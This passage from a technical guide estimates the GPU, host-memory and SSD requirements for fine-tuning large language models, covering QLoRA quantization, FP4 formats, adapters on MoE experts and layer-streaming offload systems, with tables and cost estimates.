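The first is a 4-bit number format called NormalFloat, or NF4. The program splits each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so they all lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, with many small values and few large ones, so the levels are closer together near zero. If the largest weight in a block is 0.05, a weight of 0.011 becomes 0.22 after division, and the nearest level is 0.246. When the program later multiplies by 0.05 to recover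 the weight, it gets 0.0123 instead of 0.011.

To undo the division, the program has to keep each block's largest value, called its scale. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per parameter. Double quantization stores these scales in 8 bits each, and every group of 256 scales shares one 32-bit scale of its own. The overhead falls to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per parameter, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

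The third technique, paged optimizers, handles brief peaks in memory use. If the GPU runs out of memory, Nvidia's unified memory system moves the optimizer state to host memory and brings it back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues did not measure the slowdown from paging in detail, but a 65-billion-parameter model trained as fast with paging as without it at a batch size of 16.

With these techniques, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a single 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. They put ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the same model at over 780 GB, which matches the count of 12 bytes per parameter. They also fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU in less than 12 hours. They estimated that this run did not quite fit in 24 GB, so it depended on paging.

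QLoRA is still widely used. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) calls it the dominant recipe when memory is tight, and proposes storing the adapters in binary form as well. That can't reduce the minimum memory much, since the adapters' 16-bit weights take only 0.4 GB in the running example. *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (2026) used QLoRA to fine-tune three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on romanized Nepali, with two old 16 GB T4 cards. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes a contest entry that used QLoRA to fit Llama 2 70B onto one 40 GB A100.

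#### Why 4-bit models take more than 4 bits

The simple count of 36 GB for the running example's 4-bit weights is too low for planning. The scales bring it to 37 GB. QLoRA also leaves the embedding table and the output layer, which translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers, in 16 bits. In Qwen2.5-72B these hold 2.5 billion parameters and take 5 GB, so the frozen model takes about 41 GB.

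Quantization saves an even smaller share of memory in small models with large vocabularies. *QeRL* (2025) measured Qwen2.5-7B at 15.2 GB in 16 bits and 5.7 GB, or 6 bits per parameter, in NF4. Qwen2.5-14B shrank from 29.6 GB to 10.2 GB.

### FP4 formats

Newer Nvidia GPUs support 4-bit floating-point numbers in hardware, and two formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, have become common. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes MXFP4 as storing one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, and NVFP4 as storing one for every 16 plus one factor for the whole matrix. MXFP4 therefore takes 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 takes 4.5, compared with 4.13 for NF4 with double quantization.

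The new formats save time more than memory. A GPU has to look up the level each NF4 code represents before multiplying. *QeRL* compared the formats in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a lot of text. Compared with 16-bit LoRA on one H100, QLoRA with NF4 ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed, and LoRA with an NVFP4 base ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed.

*QeRL* also reports reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB H100. The experiments behind its final accuracy figures used eight H100s to save time, so the single-GPU result mainly shows that the training fits in memory.

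### Going below 4 bits

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LowRA*, went further by giving each row of a weight matrix its own precision of 1, 2 or 4 bits. Their program chooses the mix that keeps rounding errors smallest within a fixed memory budget. They then trained LoRA adapters and measured perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text they found:

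| Average bits per weight | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.25 | 4.79 |
| 3 | 5.84 | 5.24 |
| 2.5 | 6.23 | 5.51 |
| 2 | 6.60 | 5.79 |
| 1.75 | 7.76 | 6.65 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that LowRA at 2.5 bits matched QLoRA at 4 bits on the 7-billion-parameter model, but QLoRA did unusually badly in that comparison, with a perplexity of 6.22. On the larger model, QLoRA scored 4.79 at 4 bits, the same as LowRA.

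In the table, the 13-billion-parameter model at 2 bits takes about 3.3 GB and the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 3.5 GB, but the smaller model predicts the text better, scoring 5.25 against 5.79 (lower is better). A LLaMA model with about 33 billion parameters takes 4.7 GB at 1.15 bits and scored 8.00, worse than either. On this evidence, someone short of memory would do better to pick a smaller model before going below 3 or 4 bits.

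Later methods may change this. *Preserve-Then-Quantize* (2026) starts the adapters from values that offset rounding errors. It beat two earlier methods by more than 10 percentage points at 2 bits, but its lead over the best earlier method was only 1.5 points at 4 bits. According to a review of the field in *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), ApiQ comes close to 16-bit fine-tuning at 3 bits, and 4 bits is now well established.

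Halving the bits also saves less than half of the total memory. Going from 4 bits to 2 cut Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning memory by 25% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger one. In the running example, a 2-bit model with its adapters would still need 26 GB before activations, too much for a 24 GB gaming card. Zhou and colleagues also say LowRA makes it possible to fine-tune the 33-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB T4, but they ran their experiments on 80 GB A100s and estimated the memory saving for that model.

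### Activations and temporary copies

LoRA trains few parameters, but computing the gradient for an adapter in the first layer still requires passing the error back through all the layers above it, including their frozen matrices. This requires activations from those layers, so the activation-memory arithmetic from full fine-tuning still applies.

In an example from Dettmers and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,048 MB in 4-bit form, and its adapters took 26 MB. With a single short sequence, the gradients of the adapters' inputs took 567 MB, which gradient checkpointing reduced to 18 MB.

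Longer texts need much more memory. In one of Unsloth's benchmarks for LoRA on an MoE model, standard software used 43.9 GB at a context of 1,024 tokens and 73.8 GB at 8,192, while Unsloth's software used 40.9 GB and 47.4 GB. Two people who fine-tune the same model with the same adapters can therefore report very different memory requirements.

The program also needs memory to expand the weights. It converts each 4-bit matrix to 16 bits just before multiplying, then discards the expanded copy, and does the same in the backward pass. The largest matrices in a layer of the running example take 0.5 GB each when expanded, which is manageable as long as the program expands only one or two at a time.

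The running example starts at about 45 GB, with 41 GB for the model and 3.4 GB for the adapters. A sequence of 4,096 tokens adds at least 6.5 GB with checkpointing, even if the program computes the output layer in small pieces. The expanded matrix brings the total to 52 GB. A 48 GB card holds 51.5 GB if its label refers to gibibytes, so the job narrowly fails to fit. At 2,048 tokens, the job needs about 48 GB and fits with 3 GB to spare. A 48 GB card is therefore enough for this job only with short sequences or with something moved to host memory.

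### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers now quantize their models themselves. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B with its experts in MXFP4, which brings the model to about 65 GB. Moonshot AI applied 4-bit rounding to only the expert weights of Kimi K2 Thinking during post-training (InfoQ, 2025), so the model could learn to compensate for the rounding errors. Anyone fine-tuning such a model can skip the quantization step and start from quantized weights that the developer has tested.

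Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in 4-bit integers too. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5*, a guide to running the model, gives the model's size as 600 GB in one place and 630 GB in another. The model's trillion parameters would take 500 GB at exactly 4 bits, and the scales and unquantized layers account for the rest.

The 1.4 TB figure for Kimi K3 also leaves out the scales. LMSYS says the model's 4-bit format is MXFP4, so the scales bring the total to about 1.5 TB, which is the better figure for planning.

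### Adapters on experts

Adapting every matrix takes little memory in a dense model but a lot in an MoE model, which has many more matrices. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers, or 14,848 in total. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, so rank-16 adapters add 442,368 trained parameters per expert. Across all the experts, that is 6.6 billion parameters, which take 105 GB at 16 bytes each. Adapting only the attention layers would take about 1.6 GB.

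The adapters are also larger in proportion to the model. They add 1% to the size of each expert but only 0.3% to the dense model in the running example, because an adapter's parameter count, r(d_in + d_out), shrinks more slowly than the matrix's, d_in × d_out, as matrices get smaller.

An optimizer that needs 7 bytes per parameter instead of 16 would reduce the 105 GB to 46 GB. Experts can also save memory by sharing part of their adapters. When LMSYS trained Kimi K3, the 896 experts in a layer shared one of the two small matrices in each adapter and kept their own version of the other. Judging by K3's total size, separate rank-16 adapters for all its experts would have about 26 billion parameters and take roughly 420 GB, which sharing cuts by about half.

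Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, which advertises LoRA training as a service, describes an adapter as only megabytes in size. That is plausible if the adapter does not cover the experts, since separate adapters for every expert in K3 would take about 3 GB in 16 bits, even at rank 1.

Leaving out the experts saves memory but may weaken the result. In *Anyone have a solution for LoRA training of recent MoE models*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that training only the attention layers left the error high, and that the program for running the model would not load adapters on the experts. One person's experience is weak evidence about quality, but it shows that the memory-saving option can't be assumed to be good enough.

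### The floor for each reference model

The floors below include the frozen model and the training state for rank-16 adapters, but not activations. The dense models have adapters on every linear layer, and the MoE models have them only on attention layers. The last column gives the extra memory for adapters on all the experts.

| Reference model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Adapters on all experts add |
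|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 GB | 9 GB | 6 GB | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 GB | 17 GB | 11 GB | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 GB | 36 GB | 21 GB | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 149 GB | 79 GB | 45 GB | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 240 GB | 120 GB | 65 GB | 20 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 TB | 670 GB | 350–400 GB | 105 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 TB | 1 TB | 600 GB | 160 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.5 TB | about 420 GB |

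Most of these figures are calculations, but some test results come close to them. Unsloth reports that 16-bit LoRA on Qwen3-Next, an MoE model with 80 billion parameters, fits on a single B200, a datacenter GPU with about 180 GB of memory. The model's weights alone take 160 GB.

The table gives total memory, and not all of it has to be on a GPU. For example, KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes fine-tuning DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model with two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards and enough host memory.

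### How estimates fail

The size of a 4-bit download is a reliable minimum for training memory only if the training software can work with the weights in that format. LMSYS trained Kimi K3 with software that holds the frozen model in 16 bits, and used the 4-bit weights only to generate text. When the trainer started, each of the 64 GPUs used up to 155 GiB. That is up to 10.7 TB in total, about seven times the size of the released model.

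Software that does accept 4-bit weights can still take more memory than expected. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training adapters on a 744-billion-parameter model spread over eight B200s. The engineers expected the frozen model to take 55 GB per GPU, but it took 110 GB because Nvidia's software kept two 4-bit copies of every matrix. The hardware needs the scales to run in the same direction as the sum, and the forward pass sums along a matrix's rows while the backward pass sums along its columns. The engineers deleted the second copy and expanded the weights to 16 bits for the backward pass, which was slower but reduced the total to 56 GB per GPU.

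They also had to write some of the software themselves. One of the open training frameworks they considered did not support LoRA, and another supported LoRA but not NVFP4. Someone who can only use standard tools may therefore be unable to fine-tune with as little memory as the published minimum, at least until those tools support both.

A file size can also understate the memory needed for fine-tuning. Unsloth offers a 240 GB version of Kimi K2.5 that runs on one 24 GB card with about 256 GB of host memory. Unsloth's guide covers generating text with these files, which doesn't show that any program can train adapters on them. For fine-tuning, 600 GB remains the safer figure.

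#### Merging the adapter afterwards

After training, many people merge the adapter into the model by computing W + BA once and saving the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but the program has to round the sum to the format of the released weights. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of an adapter survives this rounding, using one they had trained to make Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 better at long programming tasks. The typical change to a weight was 1.5% of the distance to the next number that BF16 can represent, so most weights rounded back to their old values.

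Merging into the 16-bit model lost 66% of the update, measured by its overall size. Merging into Nvidia's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit version lost 93%, and none of the adapted 4-bit weights changed. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost a similar share, along with most of its improvement on benchmarks.

Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept their update small, so other adapters may survive rounding better. In their run, the share of the update that survived rose from 7% after 5 training steps to 38% after 158. They solved the problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that the adapter learned changes that would still work after rounding. The 16-bit model's score on a programming test rose from 60.7 to 69.1.

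A simpler way to avoid the loss is to keep the adapter separate. LMSYS did this with Kimi K3, adding the adapter's 16-bit output to the 4-bit model's output. The model runs a little slower this way, but fine-tuning needs no more memory than before.

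## Using host memory, SSDs and several cards in place of GPU memory

Full fine-tuning of the running example takes roughly 870 GB, but the GPU needs to hold only one layer at a time, so a program can keep the data in host memory and pass the layers through the GPU in turn. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-72B this way on four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each, in a workstation with 1 TiB of RAM. The minimum hardware for this job depends much more on host memory than on GPU memory.

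### Streaming one layer at a time

MegaTrain, the program that Yuan and colleagues built, goes through these steps for every batch:

1. It copies the first layer's weights from host memory to the GPU. While the GPU computes that layer's output, the program copies the next layer's weights into a second buffer.
2. When the GPU finishes a layer, the program discards the weights and reuses the buffer. Every few layers, it keeps the output as a checkpoint.
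3. After the last layer, the GPU computes the error and the gradients of the output layer.
4. The program then works backwards through the model in blocks of a few layers. For each block, it loads the weights again and recomputes the activations from the checkpoint. It then loads the weights once more, in reverse order, to compute the gradients.
5. It sends each layer's gradients to host memory as soon as they are ready.
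6. The CPU applies Adam to that layer while the GPU continues with the layers below it.

The CPU does the update because the moments are already in host memory. An update on the GPU would move 8 bytes of moments per parameter across the link and back. With the update on the CPU, only 2 bytes of gradient per parameter leave the GPU.

Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, an earlier version of much the same system, give the GPU memory this needs as

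M ≤ c₁P + c₂KA + W

where P is the size of the largest layer, A is the memory for its activations, K is the number of layers between checkpoints, W is temporary workspace, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that allow for double buffers. The number of layers doesn't appear. When Yuan and colleagues stacked a test model from 28 layers to 180, the GPU allocation stayed at 3.83 GB. The formula is slightly optimistic, because the checkpoints do accumulate with depth unless the program moves them to host memory.

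In the running example, double buffers for weights and gradients take 7 GB. The activations of one 4,096-token sequence bring the total to about 15 GB, which leaves about 9 GB free on a 24 GB card.

### When the transfer costs no time

Suppose a layer has P parameters in 16 bits, so that its weights take 2P bytes. Over a link that carries B bytes per second, they take 2P/B seconds to arrive. The forward pass needs about two operations per parameter per token, so a GPU that performs F operations per second takes 2PN/F seconds to process N tokens. The transfer hides completely behind the computation if

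2PN/F ≥ 2P/B, or N ≥ F/B.

Layer size cancels out of the formula, so small and large models need the same number of tokens. A card that sustains 30 trillion operations per second (30 TFLOPS) on a 16 GB/s link needs about 1,900. The table shows the formula's results for speeds that Yuan and colleagues measured with a 14-billion-parameter model.

| GPU | Sustained speed | Link, one way | Tokens needed (F/B) |
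|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 30 TFLOPS | 16 GB/s | 1,900 |
| RTX A6000 | 57 TFLOPS | 32 GB/s | 1,800 |
| A100 | 122 TFLOPS | 32 GB/s | 3,800 |
| GH200 | 264 TFLOPS | 450 GB/s | 600 |

Published speeds usually leave out recomputing activations, so the true thresholds may be a third higher. Links also run below their nominal speed, and Yuan and colleagues got about 26 GB/s from a 32 GB/s link. Even so, two sequences of 4,096 tokens are enough to cover the transfers on any of these machines. Transfers are easier to cover in the backward pass, because it does twice as much arithmetic per layer as the forward pass and the gradients travel in the opposite direction to the weights.

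If a step processes fewer tokens than the threshold, it takes as long as the transfer, and the GPU waits. The GPU also waits if the program alternates between copying and computing instead of doing both at the same time. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second buffer from MegaTrain, its speed fell from 266 to 183 TFLOPS.

The number of tokens needed depends on the method. A frozen model stored in 4 bits needs a quarter of the traffic, so about 500 tokens would be enough on the RTX 3090. An MoE model needs more tokens, because the link has to carry all the experts but each token uses only a few. The threshold is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, which makes it about 34,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 50,000 for Kimi K3 on the RTX 3090's link.

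#### The CPU update is harder to hide

In full fine-tuning, the CPU also has to finish updating each layer in time. Adam reads a 32-bit weight, two moments and a gradient for every parameter, then writes back the weight and the moments. This moves about 26 bytes through host memory for every 2 bytes of gradient that cross the link.

Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, timed these steps for one layer of Qwen2.5-14B on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090. Their program is called SlideFormer. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds, the gradients took 25 to reach host memory and the update took 195. The CPU finished with 120 milliseconds to spare. With 16 sequences, the backward pass took only 170 milliseconds and the other two steps 197, so the GPU had to wait. (The paper gives the ratio as 0.66,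 but these timings give 0.86.)

On that desktop, the break-even point is about 21,000 tokens per batch, several times what the transfer alone requires. Falling slightly short of it makes little difference, since the GPU was still busy 93% of the time with 16 sequences. A processor with more cores may not help much, because the limit is largely RAM speed. Yang and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 cores on a server made Adam only about 10% faster.

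In the running example, the checkpoints for a batch of 21,000 tokens also take 28 GB if the program keeps one per layer. SlideFormer moves them to host memory during the forward pass and brings them back when it needs them. LoRA's adapters have so few parameters that updating them takes almost no time.

### From ZeRO-Offload to the programs of 2026

In 2021, ZeRO-Offload moved gradients, optimizer state and the Adam update to the CPU, and ZeRO-Infinity extended the method to SSDs. Both came out of work on training with many GPUs. On a single card, according to Yang and Wen, they leave the GPU idle while the CPU finishes its updates. Maurya and colleagues describe an early option meant to avoid this by starting the next step with the old weights. The developers later removed it because it made the model inconsistent.

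StrongHold showed in 2022 that the CPU can update each layer as soon as its gradients arrive. Ratel and LoHan, an earlier system from the same team, were designed to fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU with help from SSDs. LoHan supports only GPT-2, and its developers ran their speed tests with a simpler training objective that avoids the usual memory spike at the output layer. Yuan and colleagues reran Ratel's published code on a GH200 and got between 2 and 11 TFLOPS, which they attribute to slow SSD access.

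SlideFormer, Horizon-LM, MegaTrain and SlideDP (the program from Yang and colleagues) appeared in 2026. They overlap transfers, GPU work and CPU updates more fully, and they support current models. Horizon-LM and MegaTrain share three authors and most of their measurements, so they count as one piece of evidence. SlideFormer and SlideDP also share authors, but that group is at a different university and wrote its own software.

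The published speed comparisons are less reliable than the demonstrations that a model fits. Yuan and colleagues report that MegaTrain ran 12 times as fast as ZeRO-3 Offload with a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100, but only 1.84 times as fast on a GH200. When Yang and colleagues tested both programs on eight A800s with a 32-billion-parameter model, ZeRO-Offload was slightly faster, at 5,478 tokens per second against 5,396. Speed depends heavily on the hardware and batch size, and each team knows best how to tune its own program.

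MegaTrain's largest test used GPT-OSS-120B on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model needs 1.44 TB, which is close to the limit. The same machine also trained Qwen2.5-72B. On the RTX 3090, a 14-billion-parameter model used 21.1 GB of the card's 24 GB with three sequences of 8,192 tokens. That batch is 13 times the 1,900-token threshold, so the slow link should not have limited the card's speed.

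### How much host memory streaming takes

Published figures for MegaTrain's host memory use differ by a factor of four for models of nearly the same size. Yuan and colleagues report 56.7 GB with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Yang and colleagues measured 211 to 212 GiB with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Program and model | GPUs | Host memory | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTrain, 14.1-billion test model | one GH200 | 145 GB | 10.3 |
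| MegaTrain, 43-billion test model | one GH200 | 418 GB | 9.7 |
| MegaTrain, Qwen2.5-7B | one RTX 3090 | 56.7 GB | 7.4 |
| MegaTrain, Qwen2.5-14B | one RTX 3090 | 103.7 GB | 7.0 |
| MegaTrain, Qwen3-8B | four RTX 4090s | 211–212 GiB | 28 |
| ZeRO-Offload, Qwen3-8B | four RTX 4090s | 183 GiB | 24 |
| SlideDP, Qwen3-8B | four RTX 4090s | 106–109 GiB | 14 |

Yang and colleagues measured the last three rows, and Yuan and colleagues the first four.

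The GH200 results are consistent with a program that keeps only weights and optimizer moments, at 10 bytes per parameter. If the reported gigabytes are really gibibytes, as often happens, memory use for five test models of 11 to 43 billion parameters equals 10 bytes per parameter plus a roughly constant 13 to 17 GiB.

The RTX 3090 results are too low for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the moments alone would take 61 GB, more than the 56.7 GB reported. Either the program stored the moments in fewer bits on that machine or the measurement missed some of the memory. The paper doesn't mention any difference in method, and its GH200 figures contradict the RTX 3090 ones, so the 56.7 GB figure isn't a reliable guide to how much RAM to buy.

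The high figure is probably due to the number of cards. With several GPUs, MegaTrain sends a full set of gradients from each card to host memory and adds them up there. Four sets for Qwen3-8B take 61 GiB in 16 bits or 122 GiB in 32 bits. Adding 122 GiB to the expected 90 GiB for weights, moments and fixed overhead gives 212 GiB, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues measured. They don't give this as the cause, and the close match may be partly luck. SlideDP, which adds up the gradients on the GPUs and returns only one set, needed half as much host memory.

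For one card, 12 bytes per parameter is a sound planning figure. SlideFormer needs only that much even with a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because it keeps 16-bit weights and gradients for only one layer at a time. Yang and Wen say a PC with 128 GB of RAM can fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which needs 96 GB by this count.

By the same count, the running example needs 872 GB, or 812 GiB. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on smaller models, memory use rises by 14.2 GiB per billion parameters. At that rate the running example would need 1,030 GiB, slightly more than their workstation had. The job did run on that workstation, so the true figure is lower, but a machine with 1 TiB has little memory to spare. MegaTrain, ZeRO-Offload and a fourth program, RoundPipe, all ran out of memory on the same test.

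All these programs use 32-bit moments. If someone writes a version of FlashAdamW that runs efficiently on a CPU, its 8-bit moments should save as much host memory as they do GPU memory, which would bring the running example to around 500 GB or less.

### Leaving the experts on the CPU

Streaming whole layers works badly for the largest MoE models on small cards. In DeepSeek-V3, the 256 experts in one layer take 22.5 GB in 16 bits, nearly all the memory of a 24 GB card. Moving them over a 16 GB/s link takes 1.4 seconds per layer, and only a large batch would give the card enough computation to keep it busy during the transfer.

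Leaving the experts in host memory and computing them on the CPU is often better than copying their weights to the GPU. The GPU handles attention, which every token uses and has relatively few parameters. It then sends each token's intermediate result to the CPU, which runs the selected experts and sends back the output. For 512 tokens, this transfers about 7 MB each way per layer, 3,000 times less than the experts' weights. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts, so the arithmetic is small enough for a server CPU.

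This split would be much slower for a dense model, because the CPU would process most of the parameters for every token. KVCache-AI measured about 18 TFLOPS for the expert computation on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C. That is more than half the rate the RTX 3090 sustained in MegaTrain's tests, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, half as many as the running example.

KVCache-AI's KTransformers program trained LoRA adapters on DeepSeek-V3 with about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory, which is close to the size of the model at 16 bits. The user guide, *KTransformers*, instructs users to convert the 8-bit release to 16 bits before training, so the memory requirement is larger than the download size suggests. The training raised the model's score on multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa from 58% to 79%.

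KVCache-AI advertises two to four RTX 4090s, which normally have 24 GB each, but the test used two cards with 48 GB each. Two standard cards could not hold 70 GB, and three would leave only 2 GB to spare, so four is the realistic number unless the program moves more of the model to the CPU.

The same software trains adapters on Kimi K2.5 with two RTX 4090s, 1.97 TB of RAM and 200 GB of swap space (disk space used when RAM runs out). This memory again matches the size of a full 16-bit copy of the model, since a trillion parameters take 2 TB at 16 bits. That is more than three times the size of the 4-bit download. By the same rule, Kimi K3 would need 5.6 TB, more than the 2 to 4 TB that Yuan and colleagues give for a typical H200 server.

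According to the release notes for KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1*, this version uses about half as much CPU memory as the previous one under particular benchmark settings. The notes give no absolute figure. If the saving holds for DeepSeek-V3, the job would need 600 to 650 GB of host memory, and Kimi K2.5 would need about 1 TB. The saving may come from removing a duplicate, since the old version stored a transposed copy of the expert weights for the backward pass, and two 8-bit copies take as much memory as one 16-bit copy.

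The processor matters more for this method than for streaming. KTransformers runs fastest on Intel server chips from 2023 onwards, which have special instructions for multiplying matrices. It also runs, more slowly, on processors going back to 2013.

For full fine-tuning of smaller MoE models, streaming can work well if the batch is large. Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, on four H100s with 131,000 tokens per GPU in each batch. SlideDP processed 44,715 tokens per second, compared with 13,931 for ZeRO-Offload.

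### Moving the optimizer state to SSDs

SSDs are far cheaper than RAM, but using them can make training much slower. With a 20-billion-parameter model on four H100s, Maurya and colleagues found that a training step took 0.4 seconds with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer state in host memory and 67 seconds with the optimizer state on an SSD. With a 40-billion-parameter model, the optimizer update took 213 of the step's 242 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading from and writing to the SSD.

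The slowdown of 170 times is so large mostly because the machine had little computation to do in each step. The SSD traffic takes the same time per step regardless of batch size. An RTX 4090 sustaining 100 TFLOPS would need about 120 seconds to process 100,000 tokens with the same 20-billion-parameter model, so an extra minute per step would increase the running time by half at most. The relative slowdown is greatest on the fastest GPUs with the smallest batches.

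In SlideFormer, Yang and Wen found that moving optimizer state and activations to SSDs cut host memory use by 60 to 80% but reduced training speed by 30 to 50%. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of drives. They recommend moving the optimizer state first, and moving activations only for the largest models or when host memory is very short.

In the running example, the moments take 582 GB. Reading and writing them at 5 to 14 GB/s adds 1.4 to 3.9 minutes to every step. This adds 2 to 6 hours over 100 steps of 100,000 tokens, and ten times as long over 1,000 steps of 10,000 tokens. The program also writes 58 TB to the drives in 100 steps, or 580 TB in 1,000, so the buyer should check how much writing the drives are rated for.

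SlideFormer keeps the weights in RAM because reading them from an SSD would delay every pass through the model. Yang and Wen describe these as the 32-bit master weights, which take 4 bytes per parameter, so the running example would need 291 GB of host memory. This is hard to reconcile with their report that a PC with 256 GB can fine-tune models of up to 90 billion parameters, since 90 billion master weights take 360 GB. A model of that size would fit if the program kept 16-bit weights in RAM (180 GB) and put the master copy on the SSD with the moments. They also fine-tuned a 123-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090, but they don't say how much RAM that test used.

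A frozen model would suit SSDs better, because LoRA never writes to it. At 14 GB/s, reading Kimi K3's 1.5 TB takes under two minutes per pass, and a step needs two or three passes. This delay might be tolerable with a batch of several hundred thousand tokens. Yuan and colleagues suggest using SSD storage to train trillion-parameter models on ordinary machines, but MegaTrain doesn't yet support it.

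### Several cards without fast links

Datacenter GPUs have direct links between them, such as Nvidia's NVLink, while gaming cards usually communicate through the computer's PCIe slots. How much this matters depends on what data the cards have to exchange.

The simplest approach is to give each card some of the layers. Only the activations at the boundary move between cards, and for a 4,096-token sequence in the running example they take 67 MB in each direction. A 16 GB/s link carries that in 4 milliseconds. Quantized fine-tuning of the running example needs about 52 GB for such a sequence, which three 24 GB cards can hold without offloading. However, the cards wait for one another unless the program keeps several sequences moving through them at once.

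SlideDP instead gives every card the same layer and different text, then combines the gradients. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each card needs. It also puts more load on the host, because all the cards share its RAM and processor. On a server with A800s (datacenter cards), Yang and colleagues measured 15.6 GB/s when one GPU loaded a layer and 8.7 GB/s per GPU when two did so at once. SlideDP reduces the load by returning one combined set of gradients and splitting transfers into small pieces, so the CPU can start an update before the whole layer has arrived.

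Yang and colleagues also tested whether fast links matter by removing the NVLink bridges from their A800s. In small batches, it was faster with the bridges to send each card a part of the layer and let the cards exchange the parts, but faster without them to send every card the whole layer. The choice of route made a difference of up to 33%. In large batches on eight GPUs, all combinations of route and link were within 2.5% of each other, so someone who can use large batches loses very little by not having fast links.

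On four RTX 4090s, SlideDP sustained 240 TFLOPS in total with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 429 to 470 for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The RTX 4090 is fast enough that its export status needs separate checking. The memory result should also apply to slower 24 GB cards, such as the RTX 3090, because the amount of data on each card doesn't depend on the card's speed.

### Machines connected over the internet

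The same calculation applies to a group of people pooling their machines over home connections. At 100 megabits per second, 67 MB takes 5.4 seconds. If two machines each hold half the layers, the data for the running example's 10 million tokens takes about 3.6 hours to cross the connection in each direction. More machines add boundaries, but transfers at different boundaries can happen at the same time.

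Splitting by layers also works for full fine-tuning, because each machine updates its own layers and never sends their gradients to the others. Eight desktop computers with 128 GB of RAM each could hold the running example's 872 GB, at 109 GB per machine. This is only a calculation, and it assumes steady connections and software that can handle machines dropping out. Each machine would also need a GPU that can stream its share of the layers.

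Giving each machine its own text is much less practical for full fine-tuning. Each machine would have to send at least 145 GB of gradients per step, which takes over three hours at this speed, so 100 steps would take about two weeks. With LoRA, each machine would send only 0.42 GB of adapter gradients per step, which takes 34 seconds. This would add about an hour over 100 steps, but every machine would need room for the whole frozen model.

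### What the RAM costs

The table estimates the cost of server RAM for several jobs, using Yuan and colleagues' 2026 price range of $5 to $12 per gigabyte. The figure for the streamed 4-bit version of the running example is calculated from the 45 GB that the frozen model and adapters occupy.

| Job | Host memory | Cost of RAM |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion, 4-bit LoRA, streamed | 45 GB | $200–$500 |
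| 14 billion, full | 177 GB | $900–$2,100 |
| 72 billion, full, moments on SSD | 291 GB | $1,500–$3,500 |
| 72 billion, full | 872 GB | $4,400–$10,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3, LoRA with KTransformers | 1.3 TB | $6,500–$15,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, full | 1.44 TB | $7,200–$17,300 |
| Kimi K2.5, LoRA with KTransformers | 2 TB | $10,000–$24,000 |
| Kimi K3, LoRA at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | $28,000–$67,000 |

Memory prices can change quickly, so the gigabyte figures will stay useful longer than the dollar figures. Even at twice the upper price estimate, the RAM for full fine-tuning of the running example would cost about $21,000. *Horizon-LM* cites prices of around $60,000 for a single high-end accelerator and over $510,000 for a full server.

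The motherboard may limit host memory more than the budget does. Yang and Wen say current consumer systems hold at most 256 GB, which is enough for full fine-tuning of about 20 billion parameters without SSDs. Installing more than that requires a workstation or server with more memory slots, though its GPU can still be a gaming card.

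## Estimating how long the job takes

Once a machine has enough memory, the running time depends on how much arithmetic the job requires and how fast the machine does it. Full fine-tuning of the running example on 10 million tokens takes about 40 hours at the speed Yuan and colleagues measured on an RTX 3090. Training adapters on DeepSeek-V3 with the same tokens takes about three days on two gaming cards. Reinforcement learning takes longer per token because the model must first generate its training text.

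### Operations per token

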